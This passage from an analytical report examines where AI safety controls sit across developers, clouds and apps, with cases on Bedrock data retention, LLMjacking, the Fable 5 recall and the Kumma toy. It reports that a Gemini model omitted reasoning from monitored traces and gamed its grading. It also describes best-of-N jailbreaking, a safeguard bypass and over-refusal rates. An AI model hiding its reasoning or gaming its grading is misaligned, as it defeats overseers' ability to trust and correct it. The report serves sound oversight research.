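Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when given the opportunity, and found that it did not. In rare cases during training, however, the model tried to game its grading.

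The result matters to firms further along the supply chain. Suppose a bank builds an agent on another firm's model and has a monitor read the agent's reasoning. How informative that reasoning is depends on how the developer trained the model, which the bank cannot see. Few alerts could mean that the agent behaves well or that training has taught it to leave things out of its reasoning. The bank can protect itself by comparing the agent's written reasoning with its actions, such as the files it opens and the payments it makes. With open weights, more parties can introduce the problem, because anyone who fine-tunes the model before the bank gets it could make Google's mistake without noticing.

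### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can't make a model safe in isolation, because whether an output does harm depends on facts the model lacks. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline at work, while the danger is in the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

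They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Email providers can scan attachments, and browsers can block known malicious sites. These defences also work against criminals who write their own emails.

The argument is strong against refusal training. As with the doctor's question, the wording of a request for an exploit may not reveal whether it comes from a criminal or from a security tester hired by the target's owner, and more alignment training would not supply that information. A model that refuses both is useless to the tester, but if it helps anyone who claims to be a tester, the criminal can get the exploit by lying.

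It is weaker against filtering. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious can't explain it to a terrorist or to a vaccine researcher, whatever either of them says, so the developer doesn't need to know who is asking. The developer can measure the missing knowledge before release with a test like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and every copy of the weights has the same gap. In that sense, the lack of a skill is a property of the model, much as location is a property of a chip.

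Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the model's lack of knowledge is only a starting condition, because someone can fine-tune the knowledge back in or put it in the prompt, and whether anyone does depends on the world outside the model. The experiments support them on prompting. On fine-tuning, the experiments support a more limited claim, that filtering can turn a cheap and quick change into one that requires scarce data. When honest users also need a skill, as with exploits, the developer has to choose how much of it to remove for everyone, and Moonshot chose to remove rather little.

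This is roughly consistent with the end-to-end argument. The model developer can enforce the property that a model lacks particular know-how, because it can recognise a breach from the model alone, but it can't fully enforce the property that a model doesn't help attackers, because it doesn't know who the attackers are.

### Answers for the model layer

1. **What can the firm see?** Before release, a developer can measure a model's skills and how it responds to requests. After publishing the weights, it can't see what people do with their copies.
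2. **What can it do?** It can filter the training data, train refusals and decide whether to publish. It can change or withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but not a copy that someone has downloaded.
3. **How easily can someone bypass it?** Removing a refusal from open weights may take a few dozen examples. Restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out from the start takes much more data, but supplying it in the prompt is easy. Moonshot's late filtering left most of the hacking skill in place.
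4. **Who else must cooperate?** Other developers must hold back similar skills, or attackers will simply download a different model. Software owners must repair the flaws that these models can exploit.

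## Watching for misuse through another firm's cloud: Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

The fifth property is that someone notices when a customer misuses a model through another firm's cloud. A developer that keeps its weights private can in principle watch how people use the model, which Moonshot cannot do with downloaded copies of Kimi. But many businesses use a model through a cloud provider, and their requests may never reach the developer.

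Amazon Bedrock is a service of this kind, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude models. AWS used to promise Bedrock customers that no developer would see their prompts. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on condition that someone keep the traffic and check it for misuse. Since then, Anthropic, AWS and their customers have been renegotiating who should do this.

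### Why one request can look harmless

Suppose a criminal wants to steal a hospital's files and demand money for them. Over a week, the criminal asks a model to explain an error message from a login server, write a script that lists the machines on a network, speed up a bulk file copy, and make a letter about a payment sound firmer. Hospital staff ask for such things every day. Someone who saw all four requests from one account might recognise an extortion attempt.

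Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists data extortion and state-sponsored espionage among the kinds of misuse that the company's classifiers can find only by looking across many requests. Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to get around a model's safeguards by rewording the same request hundreds of times, expecting at least one version to get through.

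If a safeguard wrongly lets through each variation with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* variations gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 95%. Real variations resemble one another, so the true chance is probably lower, but a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts may still give little protection against someone who can keep trying.

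A provider could detect this attack without storing any prompts, by counting how many requests it had blocked from each account. About 297 blocked requests out of 300 would be easy to notice. The provider would need the text to detect the extortionist's series, because the model might answer all four requests, leaving no blocked requests to count.

The provider therefore has to link the keys and sessions that belong to the same user, and store the traffic long enough to compare requests. It also needs someone entitled to read what the software flags, since a hospital's own security tester may produce the same pattern as a criminal. Someone who divides the work among several providers can avoid detection by all of them, because each sees only some of the requests.

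These needs conflict with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after serving the request. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but there are no stored prompts or answers to compare it with.

### What Bedrock had promised

AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* originally promised that Bedrock would not store customers' prompts or the models' answers, or share them with the models' developers. AWS ran the models in accounts that the developers could not enter. It used automated abuse detection, but no person had access to the text.

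AWS made an exception for apparent child sexual abuse material. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock may block such an image, store it for review and report it to the authorities. A single image is enough to show the abuse, so this check does not require keeping everyone's traffic.

For other misuse, the promise put Bedrock users beyond Anthropic's accountability horizon. AWS was closer to them but had agreed not to look, much as Microsoft had with its customers' files. Businesses valued this guarantee. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* explains that it had helped Bedrock pass their legal and security reviews.

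### The change in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, especially on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for both models on every platform that offered them.

Bedrock enforced the condition through a setting. Each customer chooses how much data retention to permit, and Bedrock refuses requests to any model that requires more. At launch, Fable 5 required the setting "provider_data_share", which allowed AWS to keep the traffic and share it with Anthropic, including for human review. AWS warned customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept their old terms.

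Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had given up the neutrality that made Bedrock worth using. Anthropic would now also handle customers' data, so customers would have to revise contracts and legal records. European firms would also have to consider that US authorities could demand data from Anthropic. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner who called the change a "deal breaker". Another user had health data that they could share with AWS under an existing agreement but not with Anthropic.

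Farris also objected to how AWS introduced the setting. Anyone with a suitable key could use one command to allow sharing for a whole account, and security teams had no warning. AWS provided a way to forbid this across an organisation, but Farris says the instructions were not available at launch.

AWS wrote that the data would leave AWS, but Anthropic wrote in a support article that retained Bedrock data would stay there. Farris suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read the data inside AWS's storage.

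The objections are strongest for firms with legal duties of confidentiality, but weaker as an argument against retention in general, because a promise that nobody will look at the data also protects the extortionist. Most of the critics' complaints were about who would hold and read the data, so a compromise was possible.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced such a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system with three optional parts:

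- The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account.
- The customer can encrypt the data with keys that it controls.
- Automated systems can check the data without any human review by Anthropic.

The automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. They send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Wells Fargo's head of information security said the bank keeps custody of the data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

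Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators classify as globally systemically important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were self-selected large buyers. Their support is good evidence that banks can accept the design, but it doesn't show how much misuse the system will catch, and Anthropic's announcement includes no detection rates.

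Help Net Security adds that Anthropic has not stated how long the rolling window is. If it were 30 days, two requests made 31 days apart would never appear in it together. An attacker could exploit this, but only by working very slowly.

OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August that also lets customers store the data on their own infrastructure, according to The Stack. The two developers' models differ more under Bedrock's standard terms, which have AWS keep all traffic for Fable but, for most OpenAI models, only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days.

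OpenAI's arrangement intrudes less on honest customers, but it can lose the context needed to recognise a series of requests as misuse. If a classifier flagged only the extortionist's letter, AWS would store the letter but not the earlier requests about the network and the files. If it flagged none of the requests, there would be nothing to examine later.

### Who handles the traffic now

By September AWS had also changed the standard terms for customers outside EFS. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* records a user still choosing the sharing setting on 5 July to access Fable 5. When Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September, AWS required a different setting, "aws_review", under which Amazon's own staff do the review. The next day ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, detected that AWS had removed a sentence about transferring content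 to Anthropic.

The late-November version of AWS's *Data retention* confirms this arrangement for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on its main cloud. AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, may review them itself and does not share them with Anthropic. The old sharing setting still exists, but choosing it no longer shares any data. On AWS's separate European Sovereign Cloud, the terms limit human review to traffic a classifier has flagged.

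The table compares the arrangements for Claude models on Bedrock.

| Arrangement | Where the traffic is stored | Who scans the stored traffic | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, such as Opus 4.8 | Nowhere | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fable 5 at its June launch | With AWS or Anthropic (their accounts differed) | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fable models now, on standard terms | With AWS | AWS | AWS |
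| Fable models now, for firms eligible for EFS | Nowhere, if they choose zero retention | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fable models under EFS, as planned | In the customer's own cloud account | Anthropic's automated systems | The customer |

The second-last row describes a temporary gap. Until EFS is ready, eligible firms can use Fable with zero data retention for their internal work. On Bedrock this lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to these firms, and that Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement if they misuse it. But nobody can search a month of their traffic for a pattern, so for now Anthropic has given up the kind of detection it introduced retention for, in the case of these firms.

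Anthropic has lost some of its ability to study jailbreaks under the standard terms too. In June it justified retention partly by the need to "research and mitigate jailbreaks". AWS can tell Anthropic about a new jailbreak that its reviewers find on Bedrock, but Anthropic's researchers can't search the stored prompts for similar ones. They also can't compare a suspicious series of prompts on Bedrock with one on Google's cloud, where Google also holds the retained data.

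AWS has more power to act than before June. If its systems find a possible violation, it may email the customer for an explanation. It can suspend the customer's access to a model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply. Suspending a firm that serves the public also cuts off its honest users, a problem covered in the next case.

How well EFS will work depends on who the customer is. An honest firm will want to act on an alert, a firm whose credentials have been stolen may not be able to, and a dishonest firm has an incentive to ignore it.

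### An honest firm with one bad employee

Suppose an employee at a bank uses Fable to look for ways into a competitor's systems. The automated monitor detects the pattern and alerts the bank's security team.

The bank's team is better placed to investigate than Anthropic or AWS. It can find out who used the account and whether the bank had hired that person to test the competitor's systems with permission. It can compare the requests with other evidence, such as door records and emails. It can also suspend the employee without cutting off thousands of colleagues. This fits the end-to-end argument because the customer, unlike the firms below it, knows what would count as a breach.

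Customers also have practical reasons to review the alerts themselves. Anthropic cites privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, which firms may show only to people with the right training and clearance. A customer's own reviewers may already have both.

The design requires the firm to have enough reviewers. Suppose a bank sends two million requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Reviewing those 200 false alarms would take about 17 hours a day at five minutes each. A large bank has the staff for this, but a small firm might let the alerts pile up. The bank must also keep the people it monitors from accessing the logs, because an employee who administers the cloud account might be able to delete the evidence.

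### A firm whose credentials were stolen

An outsider could also use the firm's account. Theft of access to language models is called LLMjacking, and Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes how criminals make money from it. The report draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated across several cloud and model providers.

The criminals often begin with a key or password left in public code, or with a stolen log-in session. They then switch on model services in the victim's account. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one incident in which the thieves made more than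 500,000 requests in less than eight hours.

Some thieves resell stolen access through gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers". One such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while a victim company faced almost $1 million in costs. The practice seems to be widespread. Techzine reports that security researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Those figures cover attempts on exposed AI systems, so they don't show how many real firms had their access stolen.

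Many signs of theft are visible without reading a prompt. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used the model services that the thieves switched on, so the activation alone should have raised an alarm. A sudden jump in requests or spending is another sign. One thief tried to avoid controls by repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people. Monitoring each account separately could miss this, but monitoring the whole company would show their combined usage.

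Victims often don't check for misuse in time. According to Unit 42, a security research group, many providers set no limit on an account's use and send bills only periodically. At $100,000 a day, a firm that waited 30 days for its bill would owe $3 million. Google advises firms to set spending caps, strengthen log-ins and limit which models each key can use.

An organisation can also use Bedrock's retention setting to stop a thief with an ordinary key from switching on Fable, by forbidding all its accounts from allowing retention. This does not protect older models that need no retention, or Fable at a firm approved for zero retention.

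Spending alerts are less effective against a thief who makes few requests. If a company makes a million requests a day, an extra 500 will hardly affect its bill. Their content may still look out of place, for example if questions about industrial control systems start coming from an insurer's account. Anthropic argues that it needs stored traffic partly to detect stolen credentials. Help Net Security agrees that requests made with a stolen key can look ordinary one at a time.

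Reselling makes the series harder to interpret. A mixer can send many criminals' requests through one victim's account, and may spread one criminal's requests over several victims. Under EFS each victim keeps its own logs and receives its own alerts, so ten firms might each see a tenth of an attack. Anthropic would need to compare signals across customers to see the whole attack, and it did not explain in its announcement whether EFS will allow this.

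The victim will probably cooperate, since it is paying the bill. But a thief who has taken over the cloud account that holds the logs may be able to delete them or switch off the alerts. A firm that uses EFS should therefore keep its logs in a separate account with different credentials.

### A firm that is itself the attacker

If the customer is a company set up to carry out cyberattacks, EFS would send the alerts to the attackers. They could ignore the alerts, or use them to learn which behaviour the monitor notices and avoid it.

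Anthropic did not say in its announcement what happens when a customer ignores alerts. Its real-time classifiers would still block some requests, but they would rarely stop attackers who made their requests look harmless. Saltzer and colleagues wanted a lower layer to keep its own check in this situation, because the end user may want the breach.

Anthropic's main protection is choosing who can join. The firms that helped design EFS include large banks and telecoms companies, which already answer to regulators and have a lot to lose. A new company with no known business would presumably find it harder to qualify. Anthropic would have to keep the checks strict as the programme grows, particularly because it plans to support products from other firms that serve eligible customers. Each extra firm in the chain makes it harder to know who the final user is. Cloud providers face the same problem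 when they check who rents their chips.

A malicious firm that doesn't qualify for EFS is subject to AWS's standard terms, which are better suited to this threat. AWS holds the logs, so the firm cannot delete them, and AWS's reviewers have no reason to hide the attack. AWS earns money from the firm, but it probably values its reputation much more than the fees from one small account.

Anthropic could strengthen EFS without collecting customers' prompts. The system could report how many serious alerts each customer had received and how many it had resolved, which would reveal a firm with 40 unresolved alerts. Since a dishonest firm could mark them all as resolved, an independent auditor with suitable clearance would also need to read a sample of the alerts. The attestation methods described earlier might let the customer prove that the approved monitor had checked a complete set of logs.

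Some customers welcomed EFS because outsiders would not read their data, and these changes would make it less attractive to them. A customer-held system can protect an honest customer from its own staff and, with good security, from thieves, but it can protect the public from the customer only if someone else can learn that the customer has ignored a warning.

### Recalling a hosted model

A developer's strongest control over a hosted model is to withdraw it, and a US government order tested that control on Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the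 first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic complied with the order but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

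Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It needed AWS's help to do this on Bedrock, where AWS runs the models in accounts that model developers can't access. InfoQ reports that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all Bedrock users. Other Claude models remained available.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Access returned on 1 July, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Bedrock was serving Fable 5 again that day.

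A developer can therefore recall a hosted model even when it runs on other firms' clouds, if those firms cooperate. Moonshot could not do this with the downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer can also repair a hosted model and return it to every user at once, as Anthropic did with the new classifier.

The recall was much broader than the order because the order depended on users' nationality, which neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers could observe. A US hospital lost access along with every foreign user. On 26 June, while the general ban was still in force, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Anthropic could be more selective this time because a provider can check an organisation's identity much more easily than each user's nationality.

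Withdrawing a model also can't undo what users have already done with it. An attacker who had obtained a working exploit on 11 June would still have it on 13 June. Suspending a single misuser's account is faster than withdrawal and does far less damage, but someone first has to identify the account.

### Answers for the cloud and model layers

1. **What can the firm see?** AWS can examine up to 30 days of Fable traffic on Bedrock under its standard terms. Anthropic cannot see that stored traffic. Neither has a stored series to examine when a customer uses zero retention.
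2. **What can it do?** AWS can suspend a customer. Anthropic can make retention a condition of access, improve its classifiers, and have a model withdrawn from every cloud.
3. **How easily can someone bypass it?** Spreading requests over several providers or stolen accounts is fairly easy for an organised group. Under EFS, a malicious customer could ignore its own alerts, though it would first have to qualify for the programme.
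4. **Who else must cooperate?** Customers must protect their keys and investigate alerts. AWS must carry out the reviews that Anthropic requires, and cloud providers must pass on what they learn if anyone is to recognise an attack that crosses from one cloud to another.

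## Filtering for a particular audience: the Kumma teddy bear

The sixth property is that a product for children gives only answers suitable for children. Monitoring on Bedrock is meant to detect people who misuse a model, but a small child who asks a teddy bear where to find matches isn't misusing anything. Answering is a breach in this case because the listener is a child, whereas a chatbot should usually answer an adult who asks the same question.

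In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a $99 talking bear from the toymaker FoloToy, said where to find knives and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. OpenAI soon cut off FoloToy's access, but the bear was back on sale before the end of the month.

### What PIRG tested

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes PIRG's tests of four toys with chatbots inside. One, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. The others were the teddy bear Kumma, the robot Miko 3 and Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, which is unrelated to the AI model of the same name.

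The testers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They raised the adult topics early in a conversation and again in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

| Topic | Grok, age set to 5 | Miko 3, age set to 5 | Kumma, no age setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects | Directions to plastic bags | Directions to plastic bags and matches | Directions to knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
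| Adult topics, short conversation | Usually changed the subject | Usually suggested asking a grown-up | Some information, then a change of subject |
| Adult topics, long conversation | Kept refusing some topics | Could not hold a long conversation | Detailed sexual content |

The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so Murray and colleagues present their results as a sample. The tests show what the toys can do but don't measure how often they do it.

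When asked about knives, Kumma mentioned a kitchen drawer and a knife block and advised the child to ask an adult. A filter that checked only for a safety warning would have passed this answer.

The sexual content came in longer conversations. In one, a tester talked to the bear about a children's cartoon and going on dates, then mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the word, listed several kinds and asked which sounded most fun. In another, Kumma brought up sexual role play involving teachers and students, and parents and children, without the tester suggesting either. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way.

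OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Miko 3 largely avoided the problem because it remembered little or nothing of what the user had said before.

Kumma's owners could also choose a different model on FoloToy's website. When the testers switched to Mistral Large, a model made by the French developer Mistral, and asked how to light a match, the bear gave four numbered steps in a playful tone, followed by a warning. The failures reported with GPT-4o were sexual content and directions for finding dangerous objects.

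Kumma's own safeguards let through unsuitable answers from two different developers' models, so replacing the model alone was unlikely to fix the problem. PIRG did not report asking both models the same questions, so the results don't show that either was safer.

### What each firm knew

FoloToy sold a teddy bear, so it knew that children would use it, even though it gave no age range. It also chose which models to offer and what checks to put around them. Parents had much less information. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring the child's experience, but the testers found that it showed nothing about how a child used the toy. Curio gave parents full transcripts.

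OpenAI received the text of conversations that ran on its model. Its usage policies required developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitored its services for violations and gave companies tools to detect harmful content, but PIRG could not determine whether toymakers had to use those tools.

OpenAI nevertheless suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's report. OpenAI's monitoring may have missed the conversations, or flagged them without anyone acting. A general-purpose monitor could easily miss them, since an explanation of a sexual term is ordinary information for an adult.

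The text probably contained clues that the user was a child, such as the cartoon and questions about a school crush. A system prompt describing a talking teddy bear would have been a better clue, though FoloToy has not published its prompt. OpenAI could avoid much of this guesswork by asking developers to declare which products are for children and then checking those products' traffic against a stricter standard.

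### Suspension, audit and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and was carrying out an audit (Malay Mail, 2025). It resumed sales after what it called "a full week of rigorous review" (Landymore, *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*). FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that it tightened its topic limits and content rules and applied them through its cloud service, where users cannot change them. A toymaker can therefore repair a talking toy after selling it, unlike a toy with a sharp edge.

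PIRG tested Kumma again in December and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches. This is good evidence that FoloToy fixed those two failures, but weaker evidence about other topics, because FoloToy knew which conversations had caused the trouble and could concentrate on them.

Accounts differ about which model Kumma used when it returned to sale. KnowTechie's *OpenAI lets the problematic AI teddy bear back in* reports that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access and that Kumma would run on GPT-5.1. Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* reports that Futurism saw GPT-5.1 among the options on Kumma's website, while AFP and the South China Morning Post reported that the toy used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy had confirmed a reinstatement.

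A menu shows which models a customer can select, but it doesn't show which one is answering or whether its developer has approved the use. FoloToy says its toys do not depend on any single provider by default, which is consistent with both accounts. The model Kumma uses therefore remains uncertain. Its behaviour may have improved because of the new rules, a different model or both.

### What cutting off a developer achieves

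The suspension could not take Kumma out of use, because the bear already worked with a Mistral model. Taking it out of use would have required every suitable provider to refuse to supply FoloToy, including any that publish open weights.

The suspension may still have put pressure on the company. A toymaker that loses its default model has to find and test a replacement, and the news may worry shops and parents. FoloToy says it chose to pause sales itself. The report, the suspension and the bad publicity came within days of one another, so nobody can tell how much the suspension contributed to the pause.

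Suspension also affects every family that owns the toy, including those whose children only ask for bedtime stories. This is easier to justify than cutting off a whole bank because of one dishonest employee, since every child who uses the bear relies on the same faulty safeguards. Evidence that the finished toy had passed a test might be a more useful condition for restoring access.

OpenAI can suspend only an account it can identify. In December 2025 Futurism reported that PIRG had found similar failures in a talking bunny for children aged three and up, made by another toymaker, Alilo. The bunny supposedly ran on GPT-4o mini. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. If the bunny did use OpenAI's model, its requests may have come through another firm's account, and OpenAI may not have been able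 to trace them to Alilo.

Opening an account takes little effort. In March 2026 PIRG's researchers built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, with little vetting, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The researchers also found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's technology. A suspended toymaker could probably return under another name unless the developer checked who was behind each new account.

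### How an application filters answers

An application firm can check a conversation at several points. Suppose a five-year-old asks a toy where the matches are.

1. The toy turns the child's speech into text. Mistakes can enter here: Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game.
2. An input classifier reads the question and can block it before it reaches the model. A simpler version looks for forbidden words. Miko lets parents block up to 15 words or phrases, but a block on "matches" would miss "the little sticks that make fire".
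3. The model receives the question with the system prompt, which might tell it to discuss only stories, animals and games, and to refer questions about danger to a grown-up. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) describes the system prompt as the main control available to product teams. The model usually follows it, but nothing guarantees that it will.
4. An output classifier reads the answer before the toy speaks. It can catch directions to the matches whichever model wrote them, so it is particularly useful to a firm that changes models.

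An age setting can change the rules at each step. For example, an explanation of how matches work may suit a twelve-year-old but not a five-year-old. The setting is only as effective as the checks that enforce it, and Miko 3 told a user where to find matches even with the age set to 5.

The firm can also limit the length of a session or make the model start over every few minutes. This reduces the risk that safeguards weaken, but the toy then forgets the story it was telling. None of the toys PIRG tested let parents limit how long a child talked to the chatbot. Miko sold a time limit, but it applied only to part of the phone app, not to the robot.

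Classifiers have to read enough of the conversation to be useful. "What are the different styles?" is harmless after a question about dancing, but not after Kumma has explained what a kink is.

### Missed answers and wrongly blocked ones

A stricter filter misses fewer unsuitable answers but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a toymaker's bears produce 10,000 answers a day, of which 100 are unsuitable. A lenient filter blocks 95% of the unsuitable answers and 2% of the harmless ones. A strict filter blocks 99% of the unsuitable answers and 10% of the harmless ones.

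| Filter | Unsuitable answers missed per day | Harmless answers blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 198 |
| Strict | 1 | 990 |
| Two lenient filters, one after the other | 0.25 | 392 |

The strict filter stops four more unsuitable answers than the lenient one, but it also blocks 792 more harmless answers. A toymaker might accept this, because a child loses little when the toy needlessly says "ask a grown-up". An adult using a general chatbot for work would be much less tolerant of needless refusals. The toymaker can choose a threshold for small children, but a model developer that doesn't know the audience has to choose one that adults will accept.

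The last row applies if the two filters make mistakes independently, so that an unsuitable answer gets through with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. Real filters often fail on the same unusual wording, so the benefit would be smaller. Checking the question and the answer separately still helps because the two texts differ.

Models often wrongly refuse difficult questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models harmless requests from tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and the models refused 30.9% of them. The rate for ordinary questions would be much lower.

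### How downstream changes alter a model's safety

An application firm adds many components to a model, including filters, and these can affect one another. Neumann and Singh (2026) call this a cascade in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They imagine an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental-health chatbot. One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's classifier labels the momentary stress a crisis, a model writes a response to that crisis, and the exchange ends in a formal report.

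Each component might pass a test on its own, so Neumann and Singh want auditors to test components in combination. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment.

Gringras provides measurements. He gave largely the same test questions to six models in four set-ups:

- The model answered directly.
- The model worked in steps and could use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- A second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first could then revise.
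- The model split the question into parts, answered each separately and combined the results, a method called map-reduce.

The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, agreeing with users to please them, and refusing the right requests. Across 60,112 scored answers, the share judged safe was 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% with tools, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce gave about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions than direct answering did.

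These averages combine models with very different results. The table gives each model's direct score and the change in percentage points after adding a critic or map-reduce.

| Model | Direct score | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +0.6 | −15.1 |
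| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three of the four tests) | 89.6% | −0.2 | +0.8 |

The critic's instructions were to look for unsafe, biased and false answers, yet it lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2. Opus led GPT-5.2 by 11.8 points when both answered directly, but by 3.2 points with map-reduce. A firm that chose a model by its score alone could easily overestimate how much safer its finished product would be.

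The test format may explain part of the map-reduce result. Most questions were multiple choice, and splitting them usually removed the answer options from the separate parts. In another experiment, changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, although Gringras also had to score the two formats differently.

The set-ups were simplified versions of what companies use, and the tests did not involve children or hour-long conversations. Gringras built the experiment mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Excluding Opus reduces the fall under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. The results are a good reason to test each finished product, but they don't predict how a particular toy will behave.

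An application firm may also fine-tune the model, and two studies found that attacks meant to draw out harmful answers succeeded more often afterward. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that the average attack success rate across five model families rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. *NeST* (2026) reports a rise from 44.5% to 53.8% across ten fine-tuned models. Both papers also present methods for repairing the damage.

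The choice of test can reverse such a result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a small Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. A toymaker would learn more from a test based on the questions children ask.

FoloToy was in a good position to test the bear. It could have tried the bear with each model it offered, in conversations as long as a child might have, and repeated the test after every change. PIRG found the failures with a $99 bear and conversations of an hour or less. The case on the EU AI Act covers whether a toymaker has a legal duty to run such tests.

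### Answers for the model and application layers

1. **What can the firm see?** The toymaker knows that its users are children and can check each question and answer. OpenAI sees the text that reaches its model but has to infer who is listening unless the toymaker tells it.
2. **What can it do?** The toymaker can block an answer before the toy speaks, shorten sessions, change models or stop sales. OpenAI can refuse requests or suspend the toymaker, but it cannot stop the toy from using another model.
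3. **How easily can someone bypass it?** PIRG's testers got past Kumma's original safeguards by continuing the conversation. A suspended toymaker can switch to another provider and may be able to open a new account.
4. **Who else must cooperate?** Toymakers must tell model developers that their products are for children, and any firm that resells access must pass this on. Other model developers must apply similar rules, or an unsafe toy can simply move to one that doesn't.

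## One firm holding the model, the app and the platform: Grok's images of real people

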